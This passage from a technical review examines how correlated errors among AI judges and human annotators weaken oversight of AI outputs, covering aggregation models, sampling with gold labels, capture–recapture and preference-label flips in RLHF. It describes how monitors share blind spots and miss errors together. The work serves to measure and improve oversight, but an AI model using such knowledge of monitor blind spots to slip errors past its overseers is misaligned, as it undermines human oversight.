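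Human panels seemed more independent, with 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes, but Kohli simulated each panel by drawing ten labels from the pooled answers to an item. This treats the annotators as interchangeable, so it can't show whether particular people tend to make the same mistakes. And if most annotators shared a misconception, it would count as the correct answer.

The formula is limited because it measures all correlation between overseers' errors, including correlation that Dawid–Skene can handle. The three original overseers in the running example satisfy conditional independence, yet the formula gives them only 2.6 effective votes, because all three are wrong more often when the model errs than when its output is correct. Kohli tested whether shared difficulty could explain the observed correlation by shuffling each judge's mistakes among items with similar levels of human disagreement.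 The average correlation fell from 0.39 to 0.06, so this kind of difficulty explains little of it.

### Different developers, similar mistakes

There is only weak evidence that using judges from different developers helps avoid shared mistakes. The most correlated pair in Kohli's panel was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found a similar pattern with newer models. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 averaged 92% accuracy on 400 RewardBench pairs, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, so their three votes were worth about 1.4 independent votes. All three made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

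Adding five smaller open-weight models to six frontier models doubled the effective votes on these pairs from 1.9 to 3.8, because the two groups made different mistakes. The majority vote of all eleven was right on 91.5% of pairs, up from 90.0% for the six frontier models. But GPT, Claude and Grok alone reached 93.3%, so a higher number of effective votes does not guarantee a more accurate verdict.

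Gorbett and colleagues give a formula that helps to explain this. If two overseers accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors on those claims have a correlation of ρ, the share of false claims that both accept is

p₁p₂ + ρ·√[p₁(1 − p₁)·p₂(1 − p₂)].

Suppose two overseers each accept 20% of false claims, and the correlation between their errors on those claims is 0.36. Both then accept 9.8% of false claims. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this share to 8.2%, while halving both error rates and keeping the correlation at 0.36 reduces it to 4.2%. In one experiment, pairing models from different families lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 but reduced the share of false claims that both accepted only from 9.8% to 8.9%.

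Dependence also makes comparisons between AI systems look more certain than they are. Hossain and colleagues repeatedly sampled 100 pairs of answers and tested whether one set of answers was better. Five models had each judged every pair with two kinds of prompt, giving ten votes per pair. A test that treated all 1,000 votes as independent found a significant difference in 79% of samples from one category, compared with 52% for a test that treated each pair as a single observation. Significance tests should therefore treat each case, rather than each vote, as one observation.

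A low average correlation doesn't guarantee a reliable majority either. Hossain and colleagues found that when a smaller group of judges shared a weakness, the average correlation could fall even as majority decisions became less reliable. They built one filter for errors shared by most judges and another for errors concentrated in a subgroup, and neither worked best in both situations. They propose using a small set of trusted examples to choose the voting rule. On eight outside datasets about factual accuracy, this procedure chose an ordinary majority vote every time.

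### Modelling the dependence

An analyst can instead include dependence in the statistical model. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, borrow a model that physicists developed for interacting magnets. Let vⱼ be 1 if overseer j flags an output and 0 otherwise. For outputs in class c, where c is "error" or "correct", the probability of a set of verdicts is proportional to

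exp[Σⱼ hⱼ(c)·vⱼ + Σⱼ<ₗ Wⱼₗ(c)·vⱼvₗ].

The number hⱼ describes how readily overseer j flags that class. The coupling Wⱼₗ is positive if j and l flag the same outputs more often than they would if they flagged independently, and negative if they do so less often. If every coupling is zero, the model reduces to the Dawid–Skene model.

The log-odds of an error are then

constant + Σⱼ [hⱼ(error) − hⱼ(correct)]·vⱼ + Σⱼ<ₗ [Wⱼₗ(error) − Wⱼₗ(correct)]·vⱼvₗ.

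If the couplings are the same for both classes, the last term disappears and the best rule is a weighted vote, though its weights may differ from those Dawid–Skene would use. If the couplings differ, the best rule also depends on which overseers agree. For example, if two overseers often share false alarms, a flag from both can count for less than the sum of their separate flags.

In one example from Balasubramanian and colleagues, judges 2 and 3 vote for a label and judge 1 votes against it. A calculation that uses each judge's true error rates but assumes the judges err independently gives the label a 97% probability of being right. The correct probability is 4%, because this combination of votes is 25 times as likely when the label is wrong as when it is right. The example shows that ignoring dependence can reverse an answer, but it is contrived, because judges 1 and 3 vote for the label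 more than 90% of the time when it is wrong and less than 30% of the time when it is right.

They also prove that methods that assume judges err independently can keep making errors no matter how many judges there are, even if each judge is better than chance and the right statistical model of the votes would make almost no errors. In the proof, nearly all the judges sometimes vote against a correct label. The right statistical model can be used to identify these cases because the vote is even more one-sided than when the label is wrong. An analyst overseeing a mostly correct model could hardly rely on this difference, since near-unanimous approval is normal for correct work.

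In the paper's experiments, six AI judges assessed whether passages answered questions, whether comments were toxic and whether summaries were accurate. The models were fitted without true labels. The version with separate couplings for each class was right in 90%, 79% and 68% of cases, compared with 82%, 72% and 61% for a weighted vote that assumed independence. These gains suggest that Kohli's negative result doesn't extend to every aggregation method. However, the paper reports only accuracy, and the classes in the toxicity and summary tests were roughly equal in size, so the results are weak evidence of how well the method finds rare errors.

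The extra couplings also require more information. With K overseers, the version with separate couplings has K² + K + 1 unknowns, including the base rate. Three overseers give 13 unknowns but only seven free frequencies. The two counts are first equal at five overseers, with 31 of each. With six overseers, 21 of the 43 unknowns describe how overseers behave on errors. In the running example, the analyst would have to estimate all 21 from 200 errors without knowing which outputs are the errors.

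A latent-factor model explains dependence through a hidden variable z, such as the misleading feature. Overseers are independent once both the true class and z are fixed:

P(verdicts | class) = Σ_z P(z)·∏ⱼ P(vⱼ | class, z).

With enough overseers, such a model could separate the outputs into errors, correct outputs with the feature, and ordinary correct outputs. But the first two groups would both be small and attract many flags, so the verdicts would not show which of them contains the errors.

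### Choosing which shared signal is quality

*CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for separating the quality of an output from confounders, which are other properties, such as length or style, that influence several judges at once. The method splits the inverse covariance matrix of the judges' scores into a sparse part, which represents direct links between particular judges, and a low-rank part, which represents a few hidden factors that affect many judges.

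One version then treats the strongest hidden factor as quality. Another uses the sparse part to find three groups of judges that are independent once quality and the confounders are fixed, then applies a tensor method to recover each combination of quality and confounder. The second version still needs a rule for which combinations represent high quality, and by default it picks those that score highest along the strongest shared direction.

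This is reasonable if quality influences the judges more than anything else. In the running example, it would pick the wrong group, because overseers flag every output with the misleading feature but only 60% of the errors. Zhao and colleagues recognise that the assumption may fail and suggest using a small set of human-rated examples instead. Rare combinations are a further problem because the number of items that guarantees accurate estimates grows with 1/π², where π is the share of the rarest combination (about 1% in the running example).

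Zhao and colleagues report that CARE reduced aggregation error by up to 26.8% across 12 benchmarks. Ahn compared it with other methods by having each combine the scores of five AI judges, then measuring how well the combined scores correlated with human ratings. On the full set of news summaries, the correlation was 0.559 for CARE, 0.561 for Dawid–Skene, 0.543 for a plain average and 0.568 for Ahn's own method, AGORA. CARE was also slightly behind Dawid–Skene on the other two full datasets. Modelling confounders gave no clear advantage in this comparison.

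AGORA addresses a different problem, that some judges are better than others. It gives more weight to judges whose scores distinguish good outputs from bad, and it uses scores on related qualities, such as coherence and relevance, to inform one another. But it assumes that judges' ratings are independent once the true quality is fixed. Like Dawid–Skene, it can therefore overestimate the reliability of judges who agree because they follow the same misleading feature.

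Ahn checked groups that contained two judges from the same model family and found that AGORA still beat a plain average in 96% of them. A plain average is also vulnerable to shared errors, so this result doesn't show that AGORA corrects them. Judges from different families can also have highly correlated errors. Ahn acknowledges that AGORA inherits any bias all of its judges share.

### Bounds instead of a single estimate

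An analyst who can't justify any model of dependence can report a range. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, show that if overseers' mistakes may depend on one another in any way, the verdicts alone are consistent with every base rate of model errors from 0% to 100%. This is because the verdicts could follow the same pattern on errors as on correct outputs, in which case they contain no information about the truth and fit any base rate. Assuming that errors get at least as many flags as correct outputs doesn't help, because the numbers could still be equal.

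Useful limits require outside evidence about reliability. Suppose checks show that an overseer's sensitivity is at least a and the specificity is at least b. If the overseer flags a share y of the outputs, the base rate x must satisfy

(y + b − 1)/b ≤ x ≤ y/a.

The upper limit holds because errors alone produce at least a·x flags. The lower limit assumes that the overseer catches every error and raises as many false alarms as b allows. In the running example without the misleading feature, y is 4.14%. If the analyst knows only that sensitivity is at least 60% and specificity at least 97%, the base rate could be from 1.2% to 6.9%. If specificity could be as low as 95%, the lower limit falls to zero.

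Chen and colleagues tried this on 1,000 chatbot responses labelled by three AI models. Experts had classified 65% of the responses as toxic. Using cautious estimates of each model's reliability, the method placed the toxic share between 46.8% and 74.4%. With only the number of votes for each response, the range would have been 30.8% to 78.8%. An analyst should therefore record which overseer gave each verdict, even when the final decision will be a majority vote. The reliability estimates came from the same 1,000 responses, so a stricter test would use a separate sample.

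The same limits can apply to a possible failure region. In the earlier group of 500 inputs with 200 errors, one overseer flags about 26% of the outputs. If the overseer's specificity is at least 97% within that group, at least 23% of the group's outputs are wrong. But specificity measured over all outputs may not hold within a single group. For a group where every input has the misleading feature, the same calculation would give an error rate of 100% even though none of the outputs are wrong.

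### Detecting some shared errors without labels

Gorbett and colleagues use contradictions to prove that some shared errors exist. They pair each claim with a complement so that exactly one of the two is true, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". They then ask two overseers about each claim separately. If both overseers accept both claims, they have accepted the same false claim, and the analyst can know this without knowing which claim is false. The consistency floor is the share of pairs on which this happens.

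Suppose two overseers judge 100 pairs and both accept the false claim in ten of them. In six of those ten, both also accept the true claim. The floor on shared false acceptance is therefore 6%, while the true rate is 10%. In the other four, both reject the true claim, so their answers are consistent and look exactly like correct ones.

The verdicts alone can't show how far the true rate of shared errors is above the floor. If both overseers accept a claim and reject its complement, they are both right if the claim is true and both wrong if it is false, but their verdicts are the same either way. Gorbett and colleagues prove that the true rate can lie anywhere between the floor and the share of pairs in which both overseers accept at least one claim in common. That upper limit is usually too high to be useful.

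The researchers tested the floor on 15 open-weight language models and four datasets. With the models' ordinary answers, it revealed 71% to 98% of shared false acceptances, largely because the models tended to answer "yes" to everything. Correcting for this tendency lowered the range to 30% to 78%. The floor did less well with some simple classifiers trained on the models' internal activity, revealing only 5% of the shared errors on one reading-comprehension dataset. Training on both claims in each pair probably made those classifiers' answers more consistent, including the wrong ones.

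For an overseer of AI outputs, the two claims might be "this output contains an error" and "this output contains no error". The overseers in the running example would probably accept the first and reject the second whenever they saw the misleading feature, so the floor would be zero however many false alarms they shared. A badly written pair can also create false evidence, because two overseers who accept both claims have made no mistake if both are true.

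The floor also doesn't identify which of the consistent agreements are wrong. Gorbett and colleagues trained a detector on labelled examples of shared errors to rank the claims that both classifiers had accepted. On familiar datasets, it ranked a random shared error as more suspicious than a random correct agreement 82% of the time. On a dataset it hadn't seen, this fell to 64%. Ranking the claims by the lower of the two classifiers' confidence scores needed no further labels and scored 71%, so it would be a better way to choose what to check first on an unfamiliar task.

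## How many checked answers are needed, and where should they go?

A gold label, one that the analyst trusts as true, can expose a mistake that every overseer makes, because it doesn't depend on whether the overseers agree. Gold labels are also expensive, costing about 16 times as much as an AI judge's score in *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025), so it matters which outputs the analyst checks.

### What only gold labels can settle

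A few gold labels can show which of the Dawid–Skene model's two classes contains the errors. The analyst fixes mᵢ, the probability that output i is an error, at 1 or 0 for every checked output and lets EM estimate the rest. In *Protecting the Dawid-Skene Algorithm against Low-Competence Raters and Collusion Attacks*, Kühne and Böhm simulated this for online communities whose members are often wrong. In one run, where members were right 40% of the time on average, the first 62 gold labels changed little. The 63rd reversed the classification of almost every item, leaving most of them correct.

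Gold labels helped these communities much more when they went to the items where members agreed most than when they went to random items. If people are usually wrong, strong agreement suggests a wrong answer. When average accuracy was above about 55%, gold labels added little, because the model already did well without them.

The overseers in the running example are much more accurate than that, but checking unanimous verdicts can still be worthwhile. In the earlier example where a harmless coding style misled all three overseers, 98 of the 141 outputs with three flags were correct. Dawid–Skene gives each of these outputs a 99.8% probability of being wrong, but ten gold labels on them would reveal about seven false alarms.

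Gold labels can also determine the base rate, which the verdicts alone don't constrain at all if overseers' mistakes may depend on one another. Gold labels can reveal errors nobody flagged, but only if the analyst checks some unflagged outputs.

### Two hundred random checks

The simplest design checks n outputs at random and uses the share that are wrong to estimate the base rate. At a true base rate of 2%, 200 checks find four errors on average and have a 9% chance of finding one or none. The standard error is √(0.02 × 0.98/200), or 1.0 percentage point. If the checks find exactly four errors, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.5% to 5%.

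Four errors give an even less precise estimate of an overseer's sensitivity, with a standard error of about 24 percentage points if the true value is 60%. *Needle in a Haystack: Label-Efficient Evaluation under Extreme Class Imbalance* (Marchant and Rubinstein, 2020) shows that the number of random checks needed to estimate recall is proportional to 1/x, which is why the earlier calculation required 4,800 outputs for a standard error of 5 points.

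Random checks do have one great advantage. Their estimate of the base rate is right on average however badly the overseers behave.

### Stratified sampling

An analyst can keep that advantage and get a more precise estimate by dividing the outputs into groups, or strata, and checking a random sample from each. Let Nₕ be the number of outputs in group h, nₕ the number checked and eₕ the number of those that are wrong. The estimated base rate is

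x = Σₕ (Nₕ/N) · (eₕ/nₕ).

The groups can come from the number of flags, the error probability that a model such as Dawid–Skene assigns, or any other measure of disagreement. For a fixed total, the estimate is most precise under Neyman allocation, which sets

nₕ ∝ Nₕ · √(pₕ(1 − pₕ)),

where pₕ is the error rate in group h. Large groups get more checks, and so do groups whose outputs are hard to call. The table applies this to 200 checks in the running example, with the overseers erring independently.

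| Flags out of three | Outputs | Share wrong | Checks in proportion to size | Checks under Neyman allocation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8,957 | 0.14% | 179 | 111 |
| 1 | 888 | 6.5% | 18 | 72 |
| 2 | 112 | 77% | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 43 | 99% | 1 | 1 |

Neyman allocation reduces the standard error from 1.0 point to 0.43, a reduction that would take about 1,060 checks if they were chosen at random. It also finds about 18 errors instead of four. More than half of the checks still go to outputs that nobody flagged, and there is an 85% chance that none of those checks will find an error.

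Only the checks on unflagged outputs protect against errors that all the overseers miss. If all three overseers miss the same 80 errors, as in the earlier example, checks on flagged outputs will find at most the other 120. The 111 checks on unflagged outputs keep the estimate right on average, but its standard error rises to 0.8 points, and there is a 37% chance that these checks find none of the 80 errors. A 95% chance of finding at least one would require about 340 such checks.

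In practice, the analyst has to guess pₕ. In *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) have a smaller model answer each question ten times. They group questions by how much the ten answers differ in meaning, and use the average agreement in each group as a stand-in for pₕ. On four benchmarks, this method needed an average of 22.9% fewer labels than random sampling to reach the same precision.

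A bad guess makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it, as long as every group gets some checks. Liu and colleagues guard against bad guesses by adding 0.75 to the square root in the Neyman formula. Since the square root is never more than 0.5, this keeps their allocation fairly close to proportional. In the running example, the adjusted allocation would lose most of the gain from Neyman allocation.

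*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) groups cases by how well an AI judge's scores predict human ones and finds smaller savings. If the judge's scores explain 80% of the variation in human scores in one of two groups and 10% in the other, having humans review the groups at different rates saves up to 12.9% of the reviews.

### Importance sampling for rare errors

Importance sampling gives each output its own chance of selection. If qᵢ is the chance of picking output i on each draw, and yᵢ is 1 if that output is wrong and 0 otherwise, the estimate is

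x = (1/n) · Σ yᵢ/(N·qᵢ),

with the sum over the outputs drawn. This is the inverse-probability weighting that analysts use to correct voluntary feedback, but here the analyst chose the probabilities and so knows them exactly.

The variance of the estimate is (1/n)·[Σᵢ mᵢ/(N²qᵢ) − x²], where the sum is over all outputs. The variance is smallest when qᵢ is proportional to √mᵢ, so an output with a 64% chance of being wrong should be eight times as likely to be checked as one with a 1% chance. In the running example, 200 draws would give a standard error of 0.48 points and find about 38 errors, a few of them repeats.

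The error probabilities are themselves estimates, so Marchant and Rubinstein update them as they go. Their adaptive method draws a small batch, obtains gold labels, revises the error probabilities for similar cases, and uses these to choose the next batch. It can also estimate measures such as F1 and recall. Write vᵢ for an overseer's verdict (1 for a flag) and wᵢ for 1/(N·qᵢ). The overseer's estimated sensitivity is then

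s = Σ wᵢyᵢvᵢ / Σ wᵢyᵢ.

After 2,000 labels, the method had the lowest or equal lowest error in estimating F1 on six of the seven datasets tested. The most imbalanced dataset had 3,381 common cases for each rare one. On product listings with 1,075 non-matches per match, random sampling and proportional stratified sampling had at least ten times the squared error of the methods that favoured likely matches. But random sampling was competitive on tweets with balanced classes.

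The guarantee requires every output that could affect the result to have some chance of selection. An analyst who used Dawid–Skene's probabilities directly to select outputs could break this condition, because the model gives the 80 shared misses almost no chance of being wrong. If their chance of selection is tiny but not zero, the estimate is usually too low and occasionally far too high, when a check finds an error with an enormous weight. Liu and colleagues found that two importance-weighted methods did no better than random sampling on their benchmarks, and attributed this to similar mismatches between the smaller model's uncertainty and the tested model's real errors.

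Pinterest uses a version with a safeguard to measure how often its users see content that breaks its rules. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, set each item's chance of selection in proportion to

views × (risk score^γ + ε).

The small constant ε gives every item some chance of being sampled, and γ controls how strongly the sample favours risky items. Compared with sampling by views alone, a γ of 1 raised the share of violations in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11. In a simulation with a 0.5% violation rate, it narrowed the confidence interval by about 46%. A γ of 4 made the interval 2.9 times as wide as a γ of 1 did, because a few low-scoring violations then had very large weights.

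Dobi and colleagues use an AI model to label the sample. Sampling can't correct the model's false alarms, so they send a random part of each sample to human reviewers. Even an expert's labels may not be accurate enough to treat as ground truth. If 2% of outputs are wrong, an expert who wrongly rejects 1% of the correct ones would raise the estimated error rate to almost 3%.

### Combining a few gold labels with many verdicts

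Prediction-powered inference (PPI) uses the overseers' verdicts in the estimate instead of using them to choose what to check. It takes the flag rate over all outputs, then uses a random set of gold labels to correct it:

x = (average verdict on the unchecked outputs) + (average of gold label minus verdict on the checked outputs).

The second term estimates the overseer's bias, so the final estimate is right on average. But it can be less precise than an estimate from the gold labels alone. One overseer in the running example is wrong on 374 outputs, while the model is wrong on only 200, so the correction varies more than the quantity it helps estimate. With 200 gold labels, the standard error rises from 1.0 to 1.4 points.

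The remedy is to give the PPI estimate a weight of λ and the plain gold-label estimate a weight of 1 − λ. When there are many more verdicts than gold labels, the best λ is about the covariance of verdicts and gold labels divided by the variance of the verdicts, or 0.28 here. The overseer can then never make the estimate worse if λ is set correctly. With N unchecked outputs and n gold labels, the variance is

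(1/n)·Var(gold) − [1/(n + n²/N)]·Cov(gold, verdict)²/Var(verdict).

The table compares the designs, again with 200 checks and independent overseers.

| Design | Standard error of the base rate | Errors found |
|---|---|---|
| Random checks | 1.0 point | 4 |
| Random checks, plain PPI with one overseer | 1.4 points | 4 |
| Random checks, weighted PPI with one overseer | 0.91 points | 4 |
| Random checks, weighted PPI with a majority of three | 0.68 points | 4 |
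| Stratified, in proportion to size | 0.66 points | 4 |
| Importance sampling | 0.48 points | 38 |
| Stratified, Neyman allocation | 0.43 points | 18 |

The last two designs have an advantage in this table because their probabilities are exactly right.

### Why a weak judge saves at most half the labels

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, ask how much any method of this kind can save. Let ρ be the correlation between verdicts and gold labels. They prove that no unbiased method can make n random gold labels worth more than

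n/(1 − ρ²)

labels, however many verdicts it adds. They also prove that ρ² is at most one half if the judge is right at least half the time but no more often than the model it evaluates. Such a judge can therefore at best halve the number of gold labels needed.

In the running example, suppose a judge makes 200 mistakes, as many as the model. The judge is most useful if its mistakes are all false alarms, so that it catches all 200 of the model's errors but half of its flags are wrong. Then ρ² is 0.49, and 200 gold labels are as useful as about 392 would be without the judge. One overseer in the example makes more mistakes than the model and misses many of the model's errors, so ρ² is only 0.16 and 200 gold labels are as useful as about 238 would be without that overseer.

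The bound assumes that the gold labels are true, that the analyst picks cases for them uniformly at random, that the estimate is unbiased, and that both the labels and the verdicts are yes-or-no. It concerns the model's average score, so it doesn't limit how useful a judge is for finding individual errors. If the judge makes only ε times as many mistakes as the model, the limit rises to 2/ε. A majority vote of the three overseers makes 96 mistakes, so ε is 0.48 and the limit is about 4.2, while the actual gain is a factor of 2.1.

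Dorner and colleagues tested the bound on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, and MT-Bench, where experts compare chatbot answers. With yes-or-no verdicts, the possible gain exceeded two only when leading models judged Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. Using the judge's stated probabilities raised the possible gain, but it stayed below two when the judge was weaker than the evaluated model. When GPT-4 judged two stronger models, the gain was below two in each of MMLU's 57 subjects.

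Later methods avoid some of these assumptions but still need gold labels. Liu and colleagues don't sample uniformly, so the bound doesn't cover their method, but their average saving of 22.9% is still well short of half. *Causal Judge Evaluation* uses gold labels to calibrate a judge's graded scores. It finds this more efficient than correcting yes-or-no verdicts for the judge's error rates, provided the gold labels come from the same kind of cases as the evaluation.

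Other papers develop the correction for error rates. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) estimates a judge's error rates from a small labelled set, then tests a hypothesis about the model while controlling the risk of a false positive. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) adds assumed limits on those rates, which can differ between groups of outputs.

This approach is difficult when errors are rare. Suppose an analyst uses 200 random gold labels to estimate one overseer's sensitivity and false-alarm rate, then applies the earlier correction formula to the overseer's flag rate. The resulting estimate of the error rate has a standard error of 2.3 points, more than twice what the analyst would get by ignoring the overseer and counting the errors among the 200. If the gold labels are a random sample of the outputs in question, weighted PPI is the better choice.

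### Planted errors

An analyst can measure an overseer's sensitivity by planting errors in correct outputs and counting how many the overseer catches. With 200 planted errors, the standard error is 3.5 percentage points, compared with 24 for 200 random checks.

Planted errors alone don't reveal the base rate, but the software engineer Harlan Mills proposed in 1972 to combine them with the real errors that testers find:

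real errors in total ≈ real errors found ÷ share of planted errors found.

If one overseer in the running example finds 60 of 100 planted errors, and checks of the overseer's 414 flags confirm 120 real errors, the estimated total number of real errors is 120/0.6 = 200, which is correct.

This requires planted errors to be as hard to find as real ones. If they are easier and the overseer catches 80 of them, the estimate falls to 150 and the analyst believes that 30 real errors remain when there are 80. *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections* (Briand, El Emam and colleagues, 1997) cites a standard work on software reliability for the claim that seeded defects are much easier to find. Reusing real errors from earlier checks only partly solves this if those errors were found because somebody noticed them. Planting many errors may also make people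 more alert, because of the prevalence effect.

### Estimating missed errors from the overlap

Capture–recapture estimates the number of missed errors without planting any. Biologists use it to estimate the size of an animal population by marking the animals they catch, releasing them and counting how many in a second catch are marked.

Suppose one overseer finds 60 errors and another finds 50, with 30 in common. The first overseer found 30 of the second's 50, or 60%. If that rate applies to all errors, the 60 errors are 60% of the total, so there are 100. In general, if two overseers find n₁ and n₂ errors and have m in common, the Lincoln–Petersen estimate is

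total = n₁·n₂/m.

Together the overseers found 60 + 50 − 30 = 80 different errors, which leaves 20 unseen. *The Application of Subjective Estimates of Effectiveness to Controlling Software Inspections* (El Emam, Laitenberger and Harbich, 1999) derives the same result from a two-by-two table. Both overseers found the same 30 errors, the first alone found another 30, and the second alone found another 20. If they work independently, they both missed 30 × 20/30 = 20 errors.

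Only confirmed errors should enter the formula. Two overseers in the running example each flag 414 outputs, with about 81 in common. Treating every flag as an error would give an estimate of about 2,100 errors, more than ten times the true number.

The estimate is too low if the same errors are easy for both overseers. Suppose that 100 of the 200 errors are easy and 100 are hard, and that each overseer finds 90% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones. Each overseer finds 120 errors, and they have 90 in common (81 easy and nine hard). The formula gives a total of 120 × 120/90 = 160. The overseers have found 150 different errors, so the formula implies that 10 remain, when in fact 50 do. If both overseers found the same 120 errors, the formula would imply that none remain, no matter how many both had missed.

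Software inspection provides a real test, because engineers often read the same document separately. On average, inspections find only 57% of the defects in code and design documents, according to a review that El Emam and colleagues cite. Briand and colleagues used data from NASA professionals who had inspected requirements documents with known defects. They compared six estimators on every possible team of a given size. The median estimate was consistently too low, and no method was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors. With four or five, the best methods, which allowed some defects to be harder to find than others, had a median error of 5% to 16%. For some of the documents, the known defects were those that had surfaced later in development, so if others never surfaced, the estimates were even further below the true number.

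*An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, by Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, also reports underestimates and attributes them to unmet assumptions. *Evaluation of capture recapture models* (2008) studied defects that arose naturally in a student project, and found that estimates were too low after one inspection but too high after two. *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*, a review by Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues, found that most evaluations recommended a method that allows for some defects being harder to find than others, but that reports of practical use were lacking.

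El Emam and colleagues tried a simpler method. They asked 30 engineers at Bosch Telecom what percentage of the defects in a piece of code they thought they had found. The estimates of total defects calculated from their answers had a median error of zero. This means only that overestimates and underestimates balanced, so individual engineers could still be far off. Even so, relying on their guesses led to better decisions about when to reinspect than never reinspecting.

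## Does modelling annotator reliability improve reward models?

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, annotators compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to score the preferred answers higher. The developer then trains the main model to produce answers that score well. If annotators consistently make the same mistake, the main model can learn to make it too.

Methods that estimate the reliability of comparisons usually improve overall quality a little, and they help much more when experimenters add a lot of noise. Researchers have reported only overall results for these methods, so there is no direct evidence that they fix rare failures. In most tests, researchers trained the main model on the comparisons without a separate reward model, so these tests are only indirect evidence about reward models.

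### What a comparison teaches

The Bradley–Terry formula, from 1952, gives each answer a reward r and assumes that annotators prefer answer A to answer B with probability

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred, and a reward gap of 2.2 gives the higher-reward response a 90% chance. Training adjusts the rewards to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising the average of −ln P(chosen preferred to rejected).

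Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that comparisons determine only differences between rewards. Annotators compare answers to the same prompt, so adding 10 to the reward of every answer to that prompt would change none of the predicted choices. The predicted chance that an annotator prefers the higher-reward answer is 88% both for two correct answers with rewards of 7 and 5 and for two wrong answers with rewards of −5 and −7. No reward value therefore marks an answer as wrong, and comparisons alone can't show how often the model errs.

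In one of their examples, a user asks who the South African president is. One model answers Jacob Zuma, which is out of date. GPT-4 answers Cyril Ramaphosa and suggests checking recent sources, and the annotator prefers GPT-4's answer. The recorded preference would be the same if both answers had been right and the annotator had liked the advice.

Many recent methods use direct preference optimization (DPO), which applies the same formula without a separate reward model. DPO measures an answer's reward by how much more likely the answer is under the model being trained than under a frozen copy of the original model.

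### How an average hides a reversed region

Sometimes the recorded choice is the opposite of the true preference. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, write p for the true probability that annotators prefer an answer and ε for the probability of a flip. The recorded probability is then

q = (1 − ε)·p + ε·(1 − p).

Suppose the true probability of preferring the better answer is 90%. If 30% of labels are flipped, the recorded probability falls to 66%. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) shows that the best-fitting reward gap is ln[q/(1 − q)], where q is the recorded probability, so the flips shrink the gap from 2.2 to 0.66. The better answer still scores higher, and more comparisons would make this clearer.

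Now suppose annotators flip the label 70% of the time on one kind of question, perhaps because the wrong answers there are more persuasive. The recorded probability is 34% and the reward gap is −0.66, so the worse answer scores higher. More comparisons of this kind would only confirm the mistake. A majority vote of three independent annotators would raise the share of wrong choices from 66% to 73%.

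If these questions make up 2% of the data, the overall flip rate is 0.98 × 30% + 0.02 × 70% = 30.8%, so an annotator's average accuracy falls only from 70% to 69.2%. Even with 1,000 comparisons with known answers, the standard error of that accuracy would be about 1.5 percentage points, too large to reveal the change. An annotator who flips 32% of comparisons of every kind would get a lower reliability score, even though most of their verdicts would be correct on every kind of question.

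The reward model may still avoid the mistake if it can't distinguish these questions from the rest, because it will then apply what it learned from the other 98% of the data. A more capable reward model that distinguishes them can learn the reversal.

### Losses that assume one flip rate

Robust DPO (rDPO) assumes that every comparison has the same known flip rate. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives its training loss as

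[(1 − ε)·L(chosen over rejected) − ε·L(rejected over chosen)] / (1 − 2ε),

where L is the ordinary DPO loss. The effect is to turn a recorded probability q into (q − ε)/(1 − 2ε), which reverses the flip formula. Conservative DPO (cDPO) takes the opposite approach and trains the model to be less confident, which turns q into (1 − ε)·q + ε·(1 − q).

The table shows both applied to the example, using the overall flip rate of 30.8%. It gives the learned probability of preferring the better answer, with the reward gap in brackets.

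| Part of the data | Truth | Plain DPO | rDPO | cDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions (98%) | 90% (2.2) | 66% (0.66) | 92% (2.4) | 56% (0.25) |
| Reversed questions (2%) | 90% (2.2) | 34% (−0.66) | 8% (−2.4) | 44% (−0.25) |

rDPO almost exactly repairs the ordinary questions, but it makes the model much more confident in the wrong answers to the reversed ones. cDPO weakens the mistake along with everything else the model learns. No single flip rate below 50% can restore the right order on the reversed questions.

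Xu and colleagues tested label flips that depend on the content. They flipped up to 40% of the labels in UltraFeedback, a public set of comparisons, according to features such as answer length. They then trained a small model, Pythia-1B, and measured how often it ranked the better answer higher on clean test data. With 40% of labels flipped, plain DPO ranked pairs correctly 51.9% of the time, cDPO 53.9% and rDPO 47.7%, so rDPO's correction for a single flip rate lowered accuracy.

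The paper's own method, FA-DPO, reached 70.8%. It uses each comparison's features to predict the probability that its label was flipped, and alternates between improving those predictions and training the main model. The benefit was smaller when a judge compared the models' written answers with those of the model before preference training. FA-DPO won 69.8% of those match-ups, compared with 67.3% for the best alternative and 64.4% for DPO.

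Of these tests, this one comes closest to a failure region, because the flips were concentrated in certain kinds of comparison. But the experimenters generated the flips with the same type of formula that FA-DPO fits, and the flips affected at least 10% of the data. A rare reversal is also harder to identify. The recorded 34% fits a true preference of 90% with a flip rate of 70% as well as it fits a true preference of 10% with a flip rate of 30%, and comparisons from that region alone can't be used to tell which is right. FA-DPO must rely on patterns in the rest of the data, and the proof that it recovers the true preferences assumes that its flip probabilities are correct.

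### Estimating each annotator's reliability

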